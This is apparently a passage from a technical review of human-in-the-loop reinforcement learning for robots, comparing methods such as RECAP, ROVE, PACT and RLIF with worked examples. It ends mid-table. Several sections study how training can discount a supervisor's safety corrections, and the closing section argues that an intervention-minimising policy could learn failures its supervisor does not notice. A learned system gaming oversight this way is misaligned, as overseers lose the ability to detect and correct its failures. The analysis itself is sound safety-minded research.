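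These rules make sense for learning, because the critic needs data on where bad movements lead. The safety risk is tolerable because software confines the gripper to a small box, about 21 by 22 by 19 centimetres in the bin task. But an observer can no longer assume the robot is doing fine just because the operator isn't intervening.

### ROVE: taking over a humanoid

The SiLRI operators held a device whose joints move in step with the robot arm's, so their hands were already in roughly the right position when they took over. Taking over a humanoid is much harder. *ROVE* (2026), published in June by researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities, splits the job between two people. A supervisor watches the robot and pauses the policy when failure seems close. A second person, who wears a motion-capture system and a VR headset, then tries to match the robot's posture with their body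 and hands. When this operator is ready, the supervisor gives them control.

The match is never perfect. The operator can't feel what the robot is touching, the software maps human joints to robot joints imperfectly, and the robot is usually close to failure. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or take a while to get used to the robot's position. ROVE calls this period the adaptation stage. The recovery stage begins once the operator makes real progress with the task.

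ROVE's reward subtracts 1 point for each step and 500 points when the adaptation stage ends or an attempt fails without help. If the operator spends 60 steps adapting and 200 recovering, the moment of takeover has a value of about −760 and the start of the recovery about −200. The 500-point penalty at the end of adaptation therefore lowers the learned value of situations that lead to a takeover, but not the value of the recovery.

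A plain average over such mixed recordings would underrate situations that a good operator could recover from, so ROVE uses "optimistic value estimation". It weights the error by 0.7 when an outcome is better than the current estimate and by 0.3 when it is worse. If the same situation led equally often to −100 and −500, a plain average would be −300, but ROVE's estimate would be −220. This gives more weight to the better recoveries in the data without assuming any that nobody has performed.

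The software then checks whether each stretch of 16 steps improved the situation more than expected. It labels the best 30% of stretches as good and the rest as bad, whether a person or the policy was in control. The policy, a VLA, learns from both kinds, with the label added to its instruction. At run time, the software steers it towards the kind of movement labelled good. A related method, RECAP, always labels a person's corrections as good.

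Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. These figures come from 20 and 30 trials respectively. HG-DAgger, which copied every human movement, including the poor corrections, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot often hesitated.

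One test suggests that the adaptation stage contaminates the data. When the team moved the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover, success at erasing the whiteboard fell to 50%. The paper reports this as a drop of 30 percentage points from its best version, but the altered system also used a longer planning horizon, which alone had reduced success to 65%. The timing of the penalty therefore accounts for 15 of those points, or three trials out of 20.

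### HandITL: removing the gesture jump

ROVE deals with clumsy takeovers after they happen, whereas *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent them. Its method, HandITL, is for a two-armed, two-handed robot with 56 movable joints, which an operator controls with sensor gloves.

An operator's hand may be open when they take over from a robot that is holding a drill. Ordinary teleoperation makes the robot's hand match the operator's, so it opens and drops the drill. Li and colleagues call this sudden change of posture a gesture jump. An operator who correctly spots a problem may still cause an accident by intervening.

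HandITL removes the jump by copying changes in the operator's hand instead of its posture. At the moment of takeover, the software stores both hand positions. From then on,

robot target = robot position at takeover + change in the operator's position since takeover

The robot hand stays still when the operator does. If the operator brings two fingers a centimetre closer together, the robot's fingers close by a corresponding amount, even if the operator's hand began wide open. Other terms in the calculation help with pinching, keep the fingers from colliding and smooth the motion. For the arms, the software adds the speed of the operator's wrists to the policy's commands, and this addition fades once the operator stops moving.

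In a task with a bread clip, HandITL cut the average jump in the hand command by 99.8% compared with switching directly to teleoperation. Two operators also tested how well they could work after taking over. When they picked up and placed small parts, they had one failed grasp in ten trials with HandITL, compared with eight with ordinary teleoperation, and their average time fell from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. Ordinary teleoperation was better for pressing a drill's trigger, with ten successes in ten trials compared with eight for HandITL. The operators needed time to get used to the relative mapping, and they couldn't feel the trigger.

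The corrections also made good training data. Li and colleagues added one hour of corrections to 20 hours of demonstrations, and the resulting policies scored 19% higher on average across three long tasks than policies trained with standard teleoperation data. Small adjustments made while the policy kept controlling the robot generally worked better than full takeovers, perhaps because they kept the robot closer to what it would do by itself.

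A correction can also go on too long. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that operators who press a button to hand back control often press it after the recovery is over. The extra recording covers situations the policy could already handle and dilutes the useful data.

### Bad movements inside successful attempts

When an operator rescues an attempt, some of the worst movements in it come from the robot. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, from June 2026, tries to remove the undeserved credit that these movements get from the rescue. Its method, PACT, learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate task progress from the camera images and the arm's position. If estimated progress drops by more than 4.5 percentage points within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch as suspect.

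At the takeover, PACT compares the critic's rating of the operator's first movement with its rating of what the policy would have done. If the critic rates the policy's movement higher, PACT treats this as an error by the critic and subtracts the difference from the values of the suspect stretch. With ratings of 0.6 for the policy and 0.5 for the operator, it would subtract the full 0.1 at the end of the stretch but only 0.005 at the beginning, where the robot may just have been exploring. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the operator's movement and away from its own.

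Compared with HIL-SERL on five tasks, PACT raised average success from 58% to 82.5%, cut the share of human-controlled steps from 47.1% to 32.3% and shortened training from 80.7 to 63 minutes. HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the value of the suspect stretches relative to the rewards that followed, while PACT's underestimated it, by a larger margin on four of the five tasks. Those rewards include the benefit of the human rescue, so a lower estimate may be the right one.

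### When the software overrules the supervisor's example

With any of these methods, a full takeover gives the person control of the robot. SiLRI and ROVE can then discount what the person did, so the robot may repeat its earlier behaviour on the next attempt.

There is a good case for letting a policy depart from its teacher. HG-DAgger's results with the knot and the whiteboard show how much damage faithful copying can do. A policy with this freedom can also become better than its teacher, and SiLRI's policies were faster than the human operators at inserting the USB plug and closing the bin. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person gives imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can always do better than one that follows the orders literally.

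However, a correction made for safety may look like a poor one. Suppose a colleague reaches towards the knot and the operator jerks the arm back. If the cameras don't show the colleague's hand, the data contain a familiar scene with an unusual movement. In SiLRI, a few such movements would increase σ. If σ rose from 0.01 to 0.10, the limit in the earlier example would rise from 0.16 to 0.70, giving the policy more freedom where the operator saw danger. Training would not lead the critic to value the retreat either, because the reward covers only success and time.

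ROVE has a similar problem. It lists pulling the hand back as a typical behaviour of the adaptation stage, and a retreat that takes time and loses progress would probably get the label "bad". PACT always treats the person's correction as right, so the robot would still learn from the retreat, but it might then learn to back away when nobody is there.

Other papers describe both benefits and risks of discounting people's input. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) has a robot learn less from corrections it can't explain. This reduced unintended learning when people's actions were irrelevant to the task, but it could also make the robot learn less from a warning about something missing from its model. *OHP-RL* (2026) argues that existing ways of handling imperfect interventions weaken the influence of corrections on the policy. Milli and colleagues found that a robot gains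 less from second-guessing people when its model of what they care about is wrong, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience.

None of the four methods separates safety corrections from poor teaching. SiLRI records only whether a person or the policy chose each movement. In ROVE, the supervisor's decision to pause is separate from the operator's correction, but the team cuts the pause from the recording and applies the same penalty whatever the reason for the pause. ROVE leaves the safety of interventions to future work. PACT stores one preference per takeover, also without a reason. Li and colleagues want to filter out "panic-induced noise", but a clumsy, panicked movement can still be a response to real danger.

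*UniIntervene++* comes closer, because it distinguishes corrective actions from safety overrides and keeps human override as an external safety layer. However, the operator uses the same SpaceMouse for corrections and overrides.

The study of eight participants can't show how common safety corrections are, because the robot was simulated and couldn't hurt anyone or break anything. Participants tended to step in when progress stalled. On a real robot, the operator could report the reason for stepping in. SiLRI's operators already use a foot pedal to take over and to correct the reward, and another signal could mean "danger". The software could then learn to avoid the situation without copying a clumsy escape from it.

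## RECAP: coaching a general-purpose robot model

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, labels every operator correction as good, whereas SiLRI and ROVE let software discount an operator's movements. RECAP starts with a large pretrained VLA and coaches it in jobs such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, while HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for a single job.

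RECAP stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) introduced the method in November 2025, along with the resulting model, also called π∗0.6. The company compares the method to learning to build boxes, where somebody shows you how, then corrects you while you try, and after that you practise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *π∗0.6* at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

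### The training cycle

Pretraining uses tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot. For each new job, the team fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of that job, which gives it a policy good enough to try the work for real. Then the cycle starts:

1. The robot attempts the job many times. It does some attempts without help. In others, an expert operator watches and can take over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake.
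2. People grade each attempt against criteria such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box. Software combines their answers into one success label.
3. The team retrains the value function on all the data collected for the job so far, uses it to score the movements, and retrains the policy.

The robot has two arms with simple two-fingered grippers and three cameras. It receives 50 commands a second. The corrections are optional, but every round includes some attempts without help.

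Each round of retraining starts from the pretrained model instead of the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this helps avoid drift. A round averages about 200 hours on one H100 processor, and one round is often enough for a large improvement.

HIL-SERL updates its policy while the operator is still working, so the operator can see within minutes whether a correction helped. With RECAP, the operator has to wait for the next version. The team lists this as a limitation, but it helps oversight, because each version stays fixed and somebody can test it before it replaces the old one.

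### How RECAP scores a movement

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. If an attempt will succeed in another 400 steps, which take eight seconds at 50 steps a second, its future reward is about −400.

The value function is a second, smaller model that predicts this number from the camera images and the instruction. It is trained on finished attempts, where the software can count how many steps remained at each moment and check whether the attempt succeeded. In practice, the software rescales the values to between −1 and 0 for each task, but whole steps are easier to follow.

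The advantage measures how a stretch of movement turned out compared with the prediction:

advantage = reward during the stretch + value at the end − value at the start

Suppose the value function predicts −400, and 50 steps later it predicts −420. The advantage is

−50 + (−420) − (−400) = −70

If that second had gone as predicted, the value would have risen to −350 and the advantage would have been zero. Instead, the robot used 50 steps and ended 20 steps further from finishing, which put it 70 steps, or 1.4 seconds, behind the prediction.

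The software compares the advantage with a threshold for that job and adds either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the instruction the policy receives. With a threshold of zero, an advantage of −70 gets the negative label. For most jobs, the team set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, only about the top 10% counted as positive.

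The advantage can also identify a mistake before its consequences appear. To make espresso, the robot has to lock a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, into the machine. Physical Intelligence explains that the robot may struggle with this step because it picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle several seconds earlier. A good value function's estimate drops at the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label.

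As in ROVE, the policy trains on good and bad movements alike, each with its label. When the robot works by itself, the software always supplies "Advantage: positive". Suppose the robot has picked up the portafilter 100 times (the numbers are invented):

| Grasp | Attempts | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 40 | 36 |
| Tilted | 60 | 4 |

A policy that copied all the recordings would grasp the handle straight 40% of the time. A policy that has learned the labels and is given the label "positive" would do so 90% of the time, because 36 of the 40 positive grasps are straight. The researchers call this method advantage conditioning.

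The general formula is

new probability ∝ p × (p₊ / p)^β

where p is the share of a movement in all the data, p₊ is its share among the positive examples, and β sets how strongly the policy favours them. With β = 1, the new probability is simply p₊, which is 90% for the straight grasp. With β = 2 it would be about 99%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make the robot move aggressively, and they found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold.

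More common reinforcement learning methods are awkward to use with the VLA. Many need the probability of a given movement, which is hard to calculate because the VLA, like a diffusion policy, turns noise into movements. The team tried an adapted version of PPO, one such method, and AWR, which copies movements with more weight on the better ones. With the same data, both had much lower throughput than RECAP on T-shirts and shorts.

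### Why a correction always counts as positive

Now suppose an operator had made the movement that scored −70. RECAP would label it positive, because the rule for corrections ignores the advantage.

Amin and colleagues say they could have calculated the labels for corrections too, but chose not to because they want the policy to treat the operator's actions as expert behaviour, as DAgger does. There is also a good practical argument for this choice, because a recovery often begins by undoing something. If the robot has folded a box flap the wrong way, the operator has to unfold it first, and for a second or two the box is further from finished. A value function trained on few such recoveries may score the start of one badly.

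However, the policy also learns to copy the operator's bad habits. If the operator takes over ten times in the portafilter example and uses a tilted grasp each time, the positive examples would then include 36 straight grasps and 14 tilted ones, so the policy would grasp the handle straight only 72% of the time. ROVE would score those ten grasps the same way as the robot's own.

The team acknowledges that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over from a running policy can be disruptive. It therefore sees corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. The robot's own attempts are still important for learning from its successes and failures. Physical Intelligence adds that a correction depends on the person recognising the right moment to step in.

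The rule also keeps an operator's safety retreat as a good example, whereas ROVE would probably label it bad. As a result, the robot may learn to back away when nobody is there, as with PACT.

### What RECAP achieved

Throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, rises when the robot fails less often or works faster. Amin and colleagues report that on espresso and diverse laundry, data from the robot's own work more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every job except diverse laundry, which was scored on its hardest item, a button-up shirt.

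On these figures, most of the gain in espresso throughput came from speed. If failures halved to just under 10%, success rose from about 80% to about 90%, which alone would increase throughput by only about an eighth.

However, Physical Intelligence says in its post that the espresso success rate also more than doubled. If so, the robot must have succeeded less than half the time before, and failures must have fallen at least fivefold. The conference paper's figure is more cautious.

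The two accounts also differ on how long the robot made espresso. The paper gives 13 continuous hours, while the post gives 5:30am to 11:30pm, which is 18 hours. The robot also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and it assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but they don't replace measured success rates.

Box assembly improved less smoothly. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. Each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Within a ten-minute limit, the final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and about 90% at labelling it. It failed more often when placing the finished box in its crate, and most failures happened because time ran out.

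This takes much more work than an afternoon with HIL-SERL. One round of 960 box attempts would take 160 hours of robot time if every attempt lasted the full ten minutes. People had to be available throughout to reset the workspace, and somebody had to grade every attempt.

Physical Intelligence built the system, chose the jobs and the competing methods, and ran the tests itself. It also tested each policy in the setting where it had collected the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well a policy would work in a different café or factory.

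### How much the corrections mattered

The amount of human correction varied a lot between jobs.

| Job | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% after the first round |
| T-shirt with a strict rule for the collar | 600 in each of two rounds | None, according to the paper | 97% success |
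| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled in the second round |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Diverse laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |

The clearest evidence that a robot can improve without corrections comes from folding T-shirts and shorts. But the robot already folded them well after learning from demonstrations, so it had many successes of its own to learn from. It was also nearly as fast as the people who had demonstrated the task, which made useful corrections hard to give.

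The collar experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one mistake. The team laid a T-shirt on the table in a position where the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say the robot learned entirely from its own attempts. But the team also recorded 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment, so the claim is true only if the training excluded them.

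Even if it did, people were still in the training loop, because the graders decided that a shirt with its collar facing down was a failure. A careless grader could just as effectively teach the robot the wrong thing and might not notice until the next version was running.

The paper has no experiment that removes the corrections from box assembly or espresso making, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the improvement on those jobs. On T-shirts and shorts, a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, did worse than the full method. This result is hard to interpret because the team says elsewhere in the paper that its best policy for that job used no corrections. The team reports that the value of corrections depends on the task and that using both corrections and the robot's own attempts generally works best.

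Corrections are likely to matter more on harder jobs, because advantage conditioning can make the policy favour better movements only among those already in its data. To find new solutions, RECAP relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions. In the factory, flattened boxes sometimes stuck together, and the robot picked up more than one. If it had never put the extra boxes back by itself, it might need a long time to do so through practice alone, whereas an operator can show it how in a few seconds.

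So corrections seem most useful when the robot has no good attempt to learn from. Once it succeeds regularly, the evidence supports letting it practise and having people grade the results.

### HABC: deciding who gets credit for a rescue

Like HIL-SERL's critic, RECAP's value function can give undeserved credit to the mistakes before a rescue, because it also learns from rescued attempts. Suppose the robot is 200 steps from finishing when it drops a bag, and an operator picks up the bag and finishes the job in 300 steps. The value function could learn to treat the drop, a serious mistake, as a short delay.

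Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), of ACE Robotics, Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, try to prevent this in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*. Their method, HABC, records who was in control at every step. If a person intervened, only the policy's movements after the last intervention get the attempt's success label, so the drop gets no credit for the rescue. The operator's movements serve as examples to copy.

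HABC also splits the value function in two. One part estimates viability, the probability p that the policy will succeed from the current situation. The other estimates efficiency, the number of steps left if it does succeed, and learns only from successes. Each movement in a successful stretch then gets a training weight:

weight = 1 + tanh((1 − p) × change in viability + p × gain in efficiency)

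The tanh function keeps the weight between 0 and 2. When success is unlikely, the weight depends mostly on whether the movement improved the robot's chances. When success is nearly certain, it depends mostly on speed. If the probability of success, p, is 0.2, a movement that raises viability by 1 on the method's scale gets a weight of about 1.66, provided efficiency doesn't change. If p is 0.95, a slow movement with an efficiency score of −0.5 gets about 0.56. The policy doesn't copy failed attempts, whereas RECAP keeps bad movements in training with a negative label.

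Fang and colleagues tested HABC with a two-armed robot on three tasks, starting from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. They began with 200 demonstrations per task and collected 100 attempts in each round. An operator took over and finished the job in about half of the attempts that were failing. The table gives success rates over 50 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC after three rounds | Best HABC version after more rounds |
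|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a marker in a pouch and zipping it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Opening a paper bag and putting a bottle in it | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Filling a snack bag and pulling the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The first two tasks improved a lot. On the snack bag, successes rose from 6 to 11 out of 50 over the first three rounds, which could easily be chance, and even the best version failed most of the time. The numbers in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because picking the best of several versions tends to pick a lucky one.

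Copying corrections without learning from the robot's own attempts worked poorly. On the pouch and the snack bag, a policy trained on equal amounts of demonstrations and corrections did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. Fang and colleagues blame the mix, which gave too much weight to situations where the robot was already in trouble. This supports RECAP's use of both corrections and practice.

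HABC also did better than a baseline called Imit-Recap, but that wasn't a fair test of RECAP because the baseline discards low-scoring movements and leaves out the text label, which is the central part of RECAP.

RECAP treats every correction as good, and HABC's weights give some evidence on whether that is reasonable, because later in training HABC scores the operator's movements as well as the robot's. Corrections got average weights of about 1.0, 1.1 and 0.95 on the three tasks, compared with 0.76, 0.68 and 0.86 for the robot's own movements in successful stretches. Since the corrections scored higher on average, RECAP's rule may be a reasonable shortcut when the operators are competent. But the weights of individual corrections varied, and the rule ignores those differences.

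### After π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence has since moved in two directions. One is towards faster learning on small, precise tasks. The company's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up but hard to line up with a tiny screw. *RL Token*, by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, keeps the large VLA and trains a small policy and critic on a compact summary of the VLA's internal signals. These small networks learn while the robot practises, as in HIL-SERL, which Xu also helped to build. The robot installed screws, fastened zip ties and plugged in cables. According to a summary of the work, *[Paper Notes] RL Token* (2026), minutes to a few hours of practice made the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast.

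RECAP produces a separate specialist model for each job, but Physical Intelligence has also trained a single model for many jobs. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this general model matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes beat their throughput. The company trained it partly on recordings from RECAP, with notes on the quality and speed of each attempt. A correction that an operator made for one espresso robot may therefore influence a model that controls many kinds of robot, which makes it harder to trace a movement back to the person who taught it. After a long search for the source of the model's ability to use an air fryer, the company found only two closely related recordings of its own and some from a public dataset.

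In the air fryer task, a person also coached the robot without taking the controls. When told only to load a sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several sessions, the company used the spoken instructions to train a higher-level policy that gives the robot its next step, so the robot could do the job without the person. Talking is easier than teleoperation, but a spoken instruction is probably too slow to stop an arm that is about to hit something.

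Physical Intelligence's models are already used outside the company. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports the company's claim that π0.6 ran a partner's laundry robot autonomously 92% of the time. That figure measures how often the robot worked without help, not the share of clothes it folded correctly. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. The people teaching such a robot may then work for the customer, while Physical Intelligence supplies the model they are changing.

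## RLIF: treating each intervention as a penalty

An operator who takes over from a robot decides when to step in and what to do next. HG-DAgger and RECAP copy what the operator does next. ROVE and PACT also use the timing, by lowering the value of whatever led to a takeover, but they combine this with a task reward. RLIF, short for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, drops the task reward. The robot learns what to avoid from the moments when a person takes over.

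*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is often easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations. Two members of this Berkeley team, Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine, later built HIL-SERL, which returned to using a task reward.

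### How the penalty works

The robot's last movement before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and all other movements get 0. The software stores both the operator's and the robot's movements and trains on them with RLPD, as HIL-SERL does.

The critic spreads the penalty backwards in time. If it discounts future reward by 3% per step, a movement that reliably leads to a takeover 30 steps later has a value of about −0.40. The robot can learn to avoid an early mistake even though only the last movement got the penalty. A policy gets the highest possible score, zero, if nobody ever takes over.

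With RLIF, nobody has to define success, which helps with tasks such as unfolding a cloth, where a reward is hard to write in code. The operator doesn't have to be skilled either, because RLIF has no term for copying the operator's movements, but the timing of the interventions does matter.

### When the operator steps in

In the simulations, a program played the operator. It used a value function to compare the robot's movement with the one it would have made itself. If its own movement was better by more than a margin δ, it stepped in with a probability of, for example, 95%, and otherwise with a probability of 5%. The program could be much better at judging movements than at controlling the robot, like a person who can see that a plug is going in crooked but couldn't insert it well.

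The table gives scores on three simulated tasks, where 100 is the score of a very good reference policy. The "random timing" column shows runs in which the program intervened at random moments.

| Task | Score of the simulated operator | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random timing | RLIF, timing based on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 73 | 43 | 88 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
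| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 54 | 107 | 109 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 80 | 94 | 109 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

RLIF's advantage was greatest with poor operators, whom it could far outperform. The timing of the penalties clearly mattered for the pen task and for walking with a poor operator. But RLIF still scored 75 or more at hopping when the penalties were randomly timed and so gave no information about which movements were bad. Something else must have helped there, perhaps the recordings that the robot started with.

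Luo and colleagues say that RLIF is on average two to three times as good as the best version of DAgger. The averages in their main table show a smaller advantage, from 1.4 times as good on the pen task to 2.1 times on the hopping task. They also found that RLIF got worse as the value function used to time the interventions became less accurate.

A person then used a 3D mouse to supervise a real robot arm. In 20 minutes, including resets and computation, the arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time. It also learned to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, with 95% success. So the timing of a real person's interventions can be informative enough for a robot to learn from, at least when an expert is watching one arm do a short task.

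### What the guarantee covers

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ the smaller of (best − judge) and (best − operator) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here "best" is the value of the best possible policy under the true task reward. "Operator" is the value of the policy the person uses to control the robot, and "judge" is the value of the policy they have in mind when they decide whether the robot is doing well. The discount factor is γ. The learned policy chooses a different movement from the operator in some share of situations and from the judge in some share, and ε is the larger of these two shares.

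Suppose the best policy is worth 90, the judge's 80 and the operator's 40. With δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the last term of the bound is 5, so RLIF's shortfall is at most (90 − 80) + 5 = 15. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes the operator's value but not the judge's, so it is (90 − 40) + 5 = 55.

The bound for RLIF is never higher than the one for DAgger, but this depends on strong assumptions. The judge's value function must be known, and the judge's policy and the operator's must both score at least as well on the intervention reward as any other policy. The theorem also assumes that the person decides whether to intervene based on the robot's full state. It allows for a person who misses a bad movement by chance, but not for one who always misses the same kind of mistake because the gripper blocks their view.

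### Learning from the supervisor's silence

A supervisor who watches without stepping in may also give the robot information. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, call the movements that people let pass "human-compatible". Their method, PVP4Real, uses no task reward. At each takeover, it trains the critic to assign +1 to the person's movement and −1 to the movement the policy had proposed. The critic then spreads these values back over earlier movements, including those nobody interrupted. Unlike RLIF, PVP4Real also trains the policy to copy the person.

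The PVP4Real experiments used a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, which a person supervised with a joystick. Each task took about seven minutes of supervision and at most 15 minutes in total. The delivery robot had to drive along a corridor with obstacles and people in it. When someone suddenly stepped in front of it, it stopped in all 20 trials, while a policy that copied a similar amount of demonstration data stopped in 60% of trials. When people walked around the robot, PVP4Real succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for copying.

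In the other task, both robots had to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. When the person turned sharply, which nobody had done during training, the four-legged robot kept up in all 20 trials, while the copied policy lost the person every time. On the physical robots, Peng and colleagues compared their method only with copying, so these results don't show whether it beats RLIF or HG-DAgger there.

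Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), look more closely at what silence means. A person is more likely to grab the controls when a robot arm swings towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because the damage would be worse. They are also more likely to do so if taking over is easy. MILE puts this into a formula:

probability of stepping in = Φ(value of the person's movement − value the person expects from the robot's movement − c)

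Φ turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. Suppose the person's movement is better than the robot's by 2. If c is 1, the person steps in 84% of the time, so when they don't, that is good evidence that the robot was doing well. If c is 3, they step in only 16% of the time, so not stepping in is weak evidence.

The researchers choose c, and the software trains two neural networks on the recordings. One is the robot's policy, and the other estimates what the person expects the robot to do, because people have to decide whether to intervene before they see its next movement.

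MILE reached 80% success on a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, after four rounds of three attempts each. In a study with ten participants, it predicted interventions better than both an ordinary neural network and a rule that always predicted no intervention. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model accounts for only the present moment, whereas people may wait for the robot to fail in a way they can still fix.

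The formula also leaves out whether the person noticed the problem. When a supervisor doesn't intervene, it attributes this to a small difference in value, a high cost of taking over or a wrong expectation about the robot. If the supervisor is looking at their phone, MILE will probably treat their silence as approval.

### Adding a reward for success

Two methods from 2026 keep the intervention signal but also reward success. *OHP-RL*, from May, treats each takeover as a preference and, like PACT, trains the policy towards the operator's movement and away from its own. A learned gate between 0 and 1 controls how strongly it does this in each situation. The gate's value increases when the critic rates the operator's movement above what the policy would do now.

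One task was to press a bell from above. A classifier rewarded the robot for pressing it, but without the preference signal the policy often moved sideways near the button, which could tip the bell over. The interventions therefore taught the robot something about how to do the task that the success label didn't capture.

The success reward mattered too. HACO, an earlier method that learns from interventions without a task reward, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of trials on the three tasks, while OHP-RL succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68%. HACO differs from RLIF, so this doesn't show that RLIF would fail. But without reinforcement learning on the success reward, OHP-RL's own success rate on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%.

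OHP-RL also gives some evidence on safety corrections, from a test in which the operator moved the arm away from danger instead of back towards the task. Both methods tested learned less from these retreats than from helpful corrections. Success at moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, which copies the operator more directly.

*Res-HIL*, from September, starts with a policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations, freezes it and trains a second policy to add small corrections. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 2. The last three movements before an intervention are penalized by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points, and only the first two interventions in an attempt count. Interventions can therefore lower an attempt's score by at most about 0.2 points, or 2% of the reward for success.

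Even such a small penalty seems to help. On the easier of two peg tasks, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, it was still at 92% after 30 minutes, and the operator had to keep stepping in. Removing the term for copying the operator hurt much more, leaving success at only 20% after 30 minutes.

### Stepping in before the mistake

An operator can give a cleaner signal if they know what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a headset to show the operator the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. Their system, PHIL, updates the plan every half second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and takes over before the robot makes the mistake.

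The policy keeps producing plans while the operator is in control. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the movements the robot made next and trains the policy to prefer those movements. It uses imitation learning, so it has no reward or critic. When the operator releases the trigger, PHIL treats the latest plan as accepted and doesn't use it as a bad example.

After five attempts' worth of corrections, a diffusion policy trained with PHIL averaged 70.3% success, compared with 44.0% for one trained with HG-DAgger on ordinary late corrections. For a VLA, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. Much of this gain seems to come from learning what to avoid. When both methods used the same early corrections, PHIL still did better at folding a towel (68% to 40%) and putting a carrot in a pot (52% to 28%), though the two were equal at picking up a banana.

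Mixing early and late corrections made PHIL much worse, with success between 0 and 20% on four tasks. An operator who sometimes notices a problem too late could therefore spoil PHIL's training data. HG-DAgger did better with the mixture than with either kind alone, and reached 60% at putting a lemon in a drawer, compared with 40% for PHIL with early corrections. Each success rate comes from 25 trials.

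The preview shows where the gripper will go and whether it will open or close, so the operator can stop some mistakes that they would otherwise see too late. It can't show that a plug will look fully inserted but have a bent pin.

### When nobody notices the failure

A robot trained with RLIF could learn to fail in ways that its supervisor doesn't see. The argument has two premises:

1. The policy learns to minimise interventions.
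2. People intervene only when they notice a problem.

It follows that a failure nobody notices scores as well as a success.

The first premise is true of RLIF by design. It is only partly true of PVP4Real, which also copies the person, and much less true of OHP-RL and Res-HIL, which reward success separately.

The second is slightly too strong, because people also step in by mistake or out of caution. But the argument only requires that some failures regularly go unnoticed, which is plausible when the robot blocks the view, the damage is inside a part, or the supervisor's attention lapses.

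For RLIF, the conclusion then follows directly, since an unnoticed failure and a perfect attempt both score zero. Suppose policy A needs help in 2% of attempts, and the supervisor notices every time. Policy B fails in 10% of attempts, but the supervisor notices only one failure in ten. In 1,000 attempts:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that go wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Takeovers, each with a penalty of −1 | 20 | 10 |
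| Failures nobody notices | 0 | 90 |
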